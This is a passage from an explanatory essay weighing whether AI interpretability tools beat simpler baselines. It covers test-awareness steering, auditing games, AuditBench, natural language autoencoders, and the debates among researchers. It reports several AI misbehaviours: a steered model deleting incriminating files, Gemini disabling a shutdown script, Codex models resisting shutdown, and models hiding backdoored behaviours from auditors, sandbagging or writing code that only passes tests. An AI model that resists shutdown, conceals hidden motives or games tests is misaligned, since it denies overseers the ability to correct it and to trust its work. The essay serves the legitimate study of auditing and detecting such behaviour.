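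All 14 directions made the model mention tests less often. Some also made it misbehave. The rate of misbehaviour was between 0% and 5% of scenarios for most directions, and at most 8–9%. In one scenario, the unsteered model refused to delete incriminating files, while the steered model did its routine work and then deleted them. Steering away from ten random SAE latents at the same strength produced no misbehaviour, so the misbehaviour was not just a result of disturbing the model. The SAE latents did not beat the simple vectors, which took only a few sentences to make.

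The 8% figure is imprecise because it comes from only 100 scenarios, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 15%. Picking the highest of 14 results also tends to exaggerate the effect. The effect also varied between tests. On 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, steering raised misbehaviour from zero to one or a few cases, compared with over 40% for Sonnet 4. On a test about financial crime, misbehaviour stayed at zero. Anthropic concluded that test awareness accounted for some of Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour, but not all of it.

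The misbehaviour has two other possible explanations. Steering may have damaged the model's reasoning, since the steered model deleted the files without discussing whether it should. The directions might also mix test awareness with something closer to ethics, though Anthropic thought this less likely because neither the prompt pairs nor the latents' labels refer to good or bad conduct. Either way, steering gave Anthropic evidence that its ordinary test could not provide, and the case has since become a leading example in arguments for judging interpretability by its usefulness.

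### The 2025 auditing game

In the Sonnet case, the researchers already knew what they were looking for, but an auditor often does not. Researchers study this problem with auditing games, in which they train a hidden behaviour or motive into a model and test whether investigators can find it.

Anthropic ran an audit in 2025 on a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5. The model had dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe, asking for tips and breaking coding conventions. A single hidden motive explained them all. The model did whatever it expected would get a high rating from reward models, the systems that score answers during training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams found the motive.

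Interpretability tools helped auditors win this game, but according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), they helped by tracing the odd behaviour back to the training data that caused it. That may not be possible in a real audit, where the relevant data could be extremely rare or might not exist as a distinct set. It is also unclear whether an ordinary text search of the data would have worked as well.

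Chatting with a model is not always enough to audit it. Sheshadri and colleagues cite another 2025 auditing game in which auditors with only black-box access failed to identify models that were deliberately underperforming.

### AuditBench

An auditing game with human players is hard to repeat, because the players can't forget the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced them with an AI investigator and built 56 models for it to audit, all based on Llama 3.3 70B and each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some of these behaviours are obvious, such as constant flattery, while others appear only in certain situations, such as a bias towards Russia's interests in policy discussions.

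Sheshadri and colleagues trained each behaviour into four models, using two ways of teaching it and two ways of teaching the model to keep it secret. Half the models learned from chats that demonstrate the behaviour, and half from 40,000 invented documents that describe it. The models often confessed at first, especially those trained on documents, which did so on about 51% of test prompts. The researchers then trained some models on examples of not confessing, and others with a method called KTO that also penalises confessions. They report that KTO reduced the confession rate to 1–2%.

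The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model and usually had one extra tool, which made 13 configurations. After writing 25,000 tokens, it gave up to ten guesses, and a run succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers ran every configuration 16 times on every model.

With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs (the first announcement, in March 2026, gave about 37%). The best tools were all black-box:

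- **Text completion**, at 58.0%, gives the model raw text to continue, outside the usual chat format.
- **User sampling**, at 53.2%, makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own.
- **Prefilling**, at 51.6%, forces the model to start its answer with chosen words.

These scores depended on a helper model that wrote many varied inputs and ran them all. When the investigator had to write the inputs itself, the same three techniques were no better than chat.

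White-box tools had mixed results. On the easiest models, which were trained on documents and without KTO, they raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%, while the best black-box tool reached 86.6%. On models trained with KTO, they made the investigator slightly worse. The strongest white-box tools were activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions in plain English about another model's activations) and a form of steering. SAEs gave little benefit overall. Steering the model towards honesty lowered success to 22.3%.

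SAEs did help in some cases. The investigator found one behaviour, scepticism towards AI regulation, in only one of 16 runs by chatting with an easy version of the model. With an SAE, it succeeded in eight runs, guided by latents about AI governance. But it succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with the best black-box tools.

A tool can reveal the right evidence and still not help the investigator, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. They describe three reasons for it:

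- The investigator often neglects the tool. In two thirds of the runs where it could use plain text completion, it never did.
- Misleading output wastes its time. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they did not have, and the investigator followed these false leads.
- It fails to turn a clue into the right guess. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only passes the given tests. SAE latents pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator went on asking general questions about puzzles and code.

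The gap could shrink as investigators improve, since Claude Haiku 4.5 is far from the strongest model available now. The setup also favoured the black-box tools. Their helper model wrote new inputs for each investigation and could take hints from the investigator, while the SAE and activation-oracle tools used activations from 50 generic prompts, which may never have triggered the hidden behaviour. A fairer comparison would run the white-box tools on the helper's inputs too.

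### Natural language autoencoders

An SAE gives an investigator a list of latents to interpret. In May 2026, Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which turn an activation directly into readable text. An NLA uses three copies of the same language model:

1. The target model, which does not change, processes some text and produces an activation *x*.
2. A second copy, the verbalizer, receives *x* and writes an explanation in words.
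3. A third copy, the reconstructor, sees only the explanation and produces an activation $\hat{x}$.
4. Training rewards the pair for making $\hat{x}$ similar to *x*, so the verbalizer learns to write explanations that contain the information the reconstructor needs.

The design resembles an SAE with a paragraph of English in place of the list of latents, and it has a similar weakness. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so a false explanation can score well if it leads the reconstructor to the right activation. Anthropic did find that the explanations became more informative as reconstruction improved.

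Anthropic tested NLAs on the Haiku model from the 2025 game, this time without giving the auditor access to the training data that had implanted the motive. The auditor found the motive in 12–15% of attempts with an NLA and in less than 3% without one, even when it had other interpretability tools. This is a large relative gain, but the auditor still failed at least 85% of the time. Repeating the audit could help. If attempts are independent, ten attempts at a 13% success rate have a 75% chance of finding the motive at least once, compared with 26% at a 3% rate. The auditor would still need a way to recognise the right answer. Anthropic's announcement gives no result for the black-box tools that did best on AuditBench, which would be the natural baseline under Open Philanthropy's criterion.

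NLAs have also produced more evidence of test awareness. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, NLA explanations suggested in 16% of cases that the model recognised a test, although it never mentioned one. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a common coding benchmark. It was below 1% in real conversations, so NLA explanations are unlikely to indicate test awareness regardless of context.

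But the explanations are sometimes false. One referred to the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" in a text that did not contain it. Readers can catch an error like this by checking the text, but they can't check a statement about the model's reasoning that way. Anthropic therefore looks for themes that recur across explanations and tries to confirm them with other methods.

NLAs also take a lot of compute. Training one requires reinforcement learning on two copies of the model, and each explanation takes hundreds of tokens. At 300 tokens per explanation, reading every activation at one layer of a 10,000-token transcript would require generating three million tokens. Anthropic considers this impractical for long transcripts or for large-scale monitoring during training. It has used NLAs for narrower jobs, including the audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before their release.

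### From trained-in behaviours to real ones

Auditing games and AuditBench both use models that researchers deliberately trained to have particular behaviours. This training can leave unusually clear traces in the activations, which would make white-box tools look better than they are. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026), partly funded by Coefficient Giving, tested how much the training method matters.

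They gave each small model one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of bringing up submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods to produce 61 models, adjusting the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They also trained 96 "students", each of which learned a quirk only by imitating another model's answers.

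Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the directly trained models, but only 16.3% of the time in students of those models. One training method, meant to be more realistic, worked the quirk into the data from a model's original training instead of adding it afterwards. Accuracy on those models averaged 10.8%. Which training method produced the easiest models to audit depended on the quirk and the underlying model. SAEs gave so little useful signal that the researchers left them out of the main results.

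These models have only about a billion parameters, and a liking for Italian food may be represented differently from a plan to deceive. Still, the study gives strong reason not to treat success rates on deliberately trained models as estimates of success in real audits. It does not show that black-box tools would do better. On AuditBench's hardest models, which were trained on chats and then with KTO, no tool of either kind beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

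Szablewski and colleagues also got their strongest results by comparing a model's activations with those of the model it was trained from. Auditors of frontier models often can't make this comparison, because there may be no version of the model that differs only in lacking the problem.

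## Should interpretability be judged by its usefulness?

The experiments so far mostly test whether interpretability does a job better than a simpler method. Stephen Casper argued for judging interpretability this way in 2023, two years before Open Philanthropy's call. Critics worry that this standard will discourage the research most likely to matter in the long run.

### Casper's engineering standard

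Casper, then a PhD student at MIT, made the argument in a series of posts called the Engineer's Interpretability Sequence. Researchers had published thousands of papers on interpretability, but engineers working on real systems rarely used the results. Casper blamed much of this on weak evaluation. Researchers would interpret a method's output without testing the interpretation, or they would test the method on a toy problem chosen for convenience.

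Casper wanted to test interpretability tools in the same way as anything else an engineer might try. A researcher could use an interpretation to predict how a model will handle unusual inputs, to make a planned change to the model, or to replace the model with a simpler program that does the same job. Casper also helped build a benchmark, discussed in an interview with Daniel Filan (2023), that tests whether interpretability tools can find Trojans, which are behaviours that someone has planted in a network to appear only after a trigger. Auditing games later used much the same idea.

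In May 2024 Casper applied the standard to Anthropic. Before the company published its next SAE paper, Casper listed ten things the paper might do and gave each a probability. Casper (2024) reported in *EIS XIII* that the paper did all three things rated above 50% and none of the seven rated below 50%. The ten probabilities added up to 3.74, so the paper did slightly less than Casper had expected. It showed that SAEs could find safety-relevant latents, but it did not find and remove a harmful behaviour better than other methods. Casper called the experiments brilliant but worried that Anthropic was "safety washing" by presenting impressive demonstrations as safety progress without testing them against baselines.

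One reader objected that steering with SAE latents was already a practical task. Casper replied that a proper test would start with a fixed list of edits and then check whether SAEs could make them as well as fine-tuning or ordinary steering. Jørgensen and Hansen's later study would not meet this condition either.

Later in 2024 Casper sorted safety-oriented interpretability work into five levels of rigour: assertion, basic science, toy demonstrations, useful engineering and net safety benefit. Casper thought the field had barely reached useful engineering. The best example was a 2023 study of the chess program AlphaZero, in which researchers extracted new concepts from the network and taught them to skilled human players. Net safety benefit is a stricter standard than Open Philanthropy's, because a tool that beats every baseline could still speed up companies' work on more capable systems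 more than their work on safety. Casper expected interpretability to favour safety on balance, since using it to remove a capability should be easier than using it to add one, but had little confidence that AI companies would use it only for good.

### Amodei and Hendrycks

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, begins with the problems caused by not understanding models. Developers can't systematically block jailbreaks or list a model's dangerous knowledge. Businesses avoid using AI where a few mistakes could be very harmful, and in areas such as mortgage assessment the law requires decisions to be explainable. Amodei was optimistic about a solution, an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. According to Longterm Wiki, Anthropic aims to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. That looks ambitious, given how often Anthropic's auditor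 missed a planted motive even with natural language autoencoders.

A month later, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott (2025) argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that years of work on mechanistic interpretability had given no insight into how AI behaves, because the field rests on a flawed assumption. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a network's behaviour by working out what its parts do. Hendrycks compares this to predicting the weather by tracking every air molecule, according to Glitchwire's summary of the essay, *Rethinking Mechanistic Interpretability in AI*.

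Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to DeepMind's change of priorities in March 2025. Their newsletter describes it as a retreat from mechanistic interpretability, while the version on the AI Frontiers website refers more accurately to sparse autoencoders. The failure of one technique is much weaker evidence against the field than a retreat from the whole field would be.

The weather comparison is a good argument against explaining everything from the bottom up, but forecasters measure pressure and temperature, which summarise what the molecules are doing. A linear probe is a similar kind of summary. The MRI scan in Amodei's comparison is also fairly coarse, since it shows tissue and not individual cells. Hendrycks's argument therefore does not rule out rough measurements of a model's internals, and these may be enough for some of Amodei's purposes.

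The two positions conflict over completeness. Blocking *all* jailbreaks would take a nearly complete account of how the model can fail, because an attacker needs only one route that the developer has missed. The evidence so far favours Hendrycks on this point. SAEs lose information that matters on unfamiliar prompts, and nobody has come close to a full account of a large model.

*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) is more hopeful about complexity. Neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so Potts thinks they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up trying to understand. This argument is only partly convincing, because people designed the training process but training set the billions of weights. Still, AI researchers can read every number in a model and repeat any experiment exactly,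 which biologists usually cannot do with living things.

Potts conceded that interpretability had produced no real safety success as of August 2025. When GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic that year, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody used the model's internals to find or fix the problem. Potts wrote this shortly before Anthropic's audit of Sonnet 4.5, which is a better candidate for such a success.

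### DeepMind's pragmatic approach

Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind once hoped to reverse-engineer whole models. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in July 2025, describes a shift from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal". The team set out its new approach that December in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. It changed course partly because it thinks that models have some clear structure behind the main features of their behaviour, plus a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. Interpretability has made progress on the clear structure but very little on the rules of thumb.

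A project in this style starts with a safety goal, such as stopping future models from behaving differently when someone tests them. Nobody can study those models yet, so the researchers choose a proxy task on a current one, such as suppressing test awareness in Sonnet 4.5. A proxy is good enough if success on it would make the researchers believe they were closer to the goal. They try the simplest methods first, including prompting, probes, steering and reading the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers), and develop a new method only if these fail.

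The team's study of shutdown resistance used only the simplest methods. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a computer terminal and had to run a command to get each new one. Partway through, a message warned that requesting the next problem would lead to a shutdown. Gemini sometimes disabled the shutdown script even when the prompt said "please let us shut you down".

The researchers read Gemini's chain of thought and concluded that Gemini was confused. It could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown, and it sometimes put the problems first. When they added an instruction that shutdown took absolute precedence, Gemini complied every time, so they did not investigate further.

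Changing the prompt tested the explanation, because a model with a strong drive to stay running would probably have kept resisting at least some of the time, although a weaker drive might have given way to a clear order. The result also may not apply to other models. Palisade, a research group, found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted when given the clearer instruction. DeepMind guessed that models trained for coding may treat the script as a puzzle to solve, but it could not check because the models are closed. Examining their internals might help here, but only OpenAI can do that.

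In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda called SAEs "pretty great" for suggesting explanations that researchers did not expect. For example, researchers using SAEs to study hallucination unexpectedly found latents that respond to whether the model knows facts about a person or thing. Steering with these latents could make the model invent facts when it would otherwise have admitted ignorance, or claim ignorance about something easy. But SAEs do worse than probes and steering vectors when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change.

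### What a probe's win should teach

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, drew a different lesson from DeepMind's harmful-intent experiment, in which ordinary linear probes beat probes on SAE latents. Marks expected that even probes on a perfect SAE might do worse than linear probes. The experiment tests whether a classifier holds up better when it depends on a few understandable concepts, which is a question about interpretability in general. Marks also argued that using a probe only as a classifier, without studying the direction it finds, does not count as interpretability. On that view, the linear probe's win counts against interpretability as a whole and is little evidence about SAEs in particular.

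Nanda replied that if people justify SAEs by their usefulness, SAEs should do well on useful tasks such as detecting harmful intent. He would have accepted a close second, but the size of the gap suggested to him that the SAEs had not found the right concepts.

Under Open Philanthropy's terms, a probe is a white-box method regardless of what its user learns from it. The experiment therefore shows that an SAE was the wrong white-box tool for this job. Researchers would have to compare the probe with a prompted or fine-tuned classifier to find out whether looking inside the model was worthwhile at all.

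More generally, Marks argues that a strong baseline can show both that a method's earlier success was less impressive than it seemed and that fewer tasks need interpretability than people thought. In the 2025 auditing game, for instance, searching the training data by meaning was a good baseline. That search does not use the model's internals, so its success mainly lowers the value of interpretability. Kantamneni and colleagues found that ordinary probes could also expose faults in datasets, but probes are white-box tools too, so this finding mostly shifted credit from one white-box tool to another.

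Marks thinks interpretability has its best chance where researchers know what they want to remove but have no data that isolates it. In a 2024 study by Marks and colleagues, a classifier that predicted people's professions from short biographies had learned to rely on gender. The researchers used SAE latents to find and remove the gender cue without labelled examples that separate gender from profession. Casper praised the study as realistic in this respect, though it was still a toy task. The study is an exception to Nanda's rule because the researchers knew the concept but could not simply train a probe for it.

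Even here, the simple baseline of deleting gendered words from the text did well. Marks accepted that the task was easier than expected but maintained that other methods would struggle with harder versions. One reader doubted that such cases would come up often, since anyone willing to put that much effort into interpretability could instead put it into creating the missing data.

### Curiosity

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected to planning research around its expected impact. Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would change the world, and they might never have developed them if they had considered only plans that would have an impact within ten years. The interpretability researcher Bau (2025) also argued for curiosity in *In Defense of Curiosity*, comparing the field to Venetian glassmaking in the 17th century. Potts lists number theory and neural networks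 among the fields once thought irrelevant. But such lists leave out the fields that stayed obscure, so they can't show how often research driven by curiosity proves useful.

Google DeepMind accepts that the most important discoveries may come from undirected work and wants part of the field to continue it. But because many researchers already prefer curiosity-driven work, it expects an additional researcher to do more good by working on a practical problem. It also allows open exploration but suggests checking after about two weeks whether the results lead to any testable predictions.

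DeepMind's favourite example makes its two-week limit look too strict. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic began the Sonnet 4.5 work by wondering what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Lindsey finds objective tasks helpful for confirming a result at the end but not for guiding the research. In another project under Lindsey, researchers spent a month or two without a clear goal, asking what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is, before they found a direction in the activations that seemed to represent it. DeepMind replies that Lindsey's team has unusually good research taste and early access to new models, where there is plenty to find. This defence is reasonable, but it implies that the two-week limit is advice for people without those advantages rather than a general rule for good research.

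Ngo also sees the pragmatic approach as part of a wider retreat from trying to solve alignment. DeepMind's Rohin Shah answered that most progress is incremental and that incremental work can substantially reduce the risk from AI. Ngo doubts that such work reliably helps and thinks it can easily do harm. Their dispute is therefore mainly about how hard alignment is, so benchmarks for interpretability tools won't settle it.

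### Gaming the proxy

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a sympathetic review of DeepMind's approach, identifies this as the main risk: the harder researchers work on a proxy task, the more likely it is to diverge from the real goal. DeepMind's own example is a lie detector that detects only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". It could get a perfect score on a benchmark and still miss every carefully planned deception.

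DeepMind recommends keeping the larger goal in view, testing on different kinds of data and replacing the proxy when it stops tracking the goal. These precautions should catch many ordinary mistakes, but they depend on researchers' judgement because the future models needed for the real test don't exist yet. One reader gave the example of prefilling the first words of a model's answer. This was among the better tools in AuditBench, but it may work partly because current models don't recognise it. The reader suggested training a model to recognise prefilling and testing the tool again. Nanda agreed that this could answer a narrow question but preferred problems that arise naturally in real models.

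### Crowding out understanding

Another critic argues that the pragmatic approach puts interpretability researchers at a disadvantage, because they do the extra work of studying a model's internals and then compete with black-box methods that skip it. In this critic's view, the projects that survive will be the ones that improved a metric, even if others taught more about how the model works. For example, natural language autoencoders can help an auditor while giving explanations that do not match what the activation contains.

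DeepMind's reply is that researchers who offer a new method have to compare it with the best alternatives, while those who offer an explanation need to show that it makes correct predictions that were not obvious. In one project, researchers compared a reasoning model with its base model and found that the two mostly differed at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait". This suggested that the base model could already backtrack but was bad at judging when to do it. The researchers then let the base model write the answers and used the reasoning model only to signal when to backtrack, which recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. It mattered little whether their method of comparing the models was the best available, because the experiment tested the explanation directly.

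*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee et al., 2026) proposes a similar standard, that interpretability claims should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A claim can meet all three conditions without beating any baseline. This answers much of the objection in principle, but funding rules can still bring the problem back. Open Philanthropy's criterion suits a new monitor better than a study of how reasoning models learn to backtrack, although the funder had other areas for basic research.

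### Goodfire as a commercial test

Goodfire is a start-up that sells tools for inspecting and changing models through their internals. It raised $50 million in April 2025, and its valuation reached $1.25 billion in February 2026, according to Longterm Wiki. These figures show that investors expect a market for interpretability, but not that the tools beat cheaper ones.

The company's own claims are broad. In *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, a podcast page from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, chief executive Eric Ho discusses "breakthrough results" in using SAEs to resolve superposition, where a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions. Korznikov and colleagues' test results were much less encouraging, with most SAE designs recovering few of the known features. Ho also describes work on the Arc Institute's DNA model. That is a more natural use for SAEs, since biologists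 don't have a full list of what such a model has learned and can't train a probe for a concept nobody has named.

Goodfire demonstrated its tool Ember in a 2025 talk at the AI Engineer World's Fair. In the demo, a chatbot agreed to keep an email address confidential and then gave it out when asked. Goodfire's Mark Bissell used Ember to find latents connected with the word "confidential" and turned up one for sensitive information by about 60%, after which the chatbot refused. A proper comparison would test many such requests, include a carefully rewritten prompt as a baseline, and count how often each approach refuses harmless questions.

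Goodfire's work with the Japanese technology company Rakuten comes closer to such a comparison. The two companies built classifiers that detect personal information in text, to protect the privacy of Rakuten's users. Google DeepMind cites their study, by Nguyen and colleagues, as an interesting exception to its own negative results, because classifiers built on SAEs seemed to do better than the alternatives. On English-only data, however, the SAE classifiers did worse.
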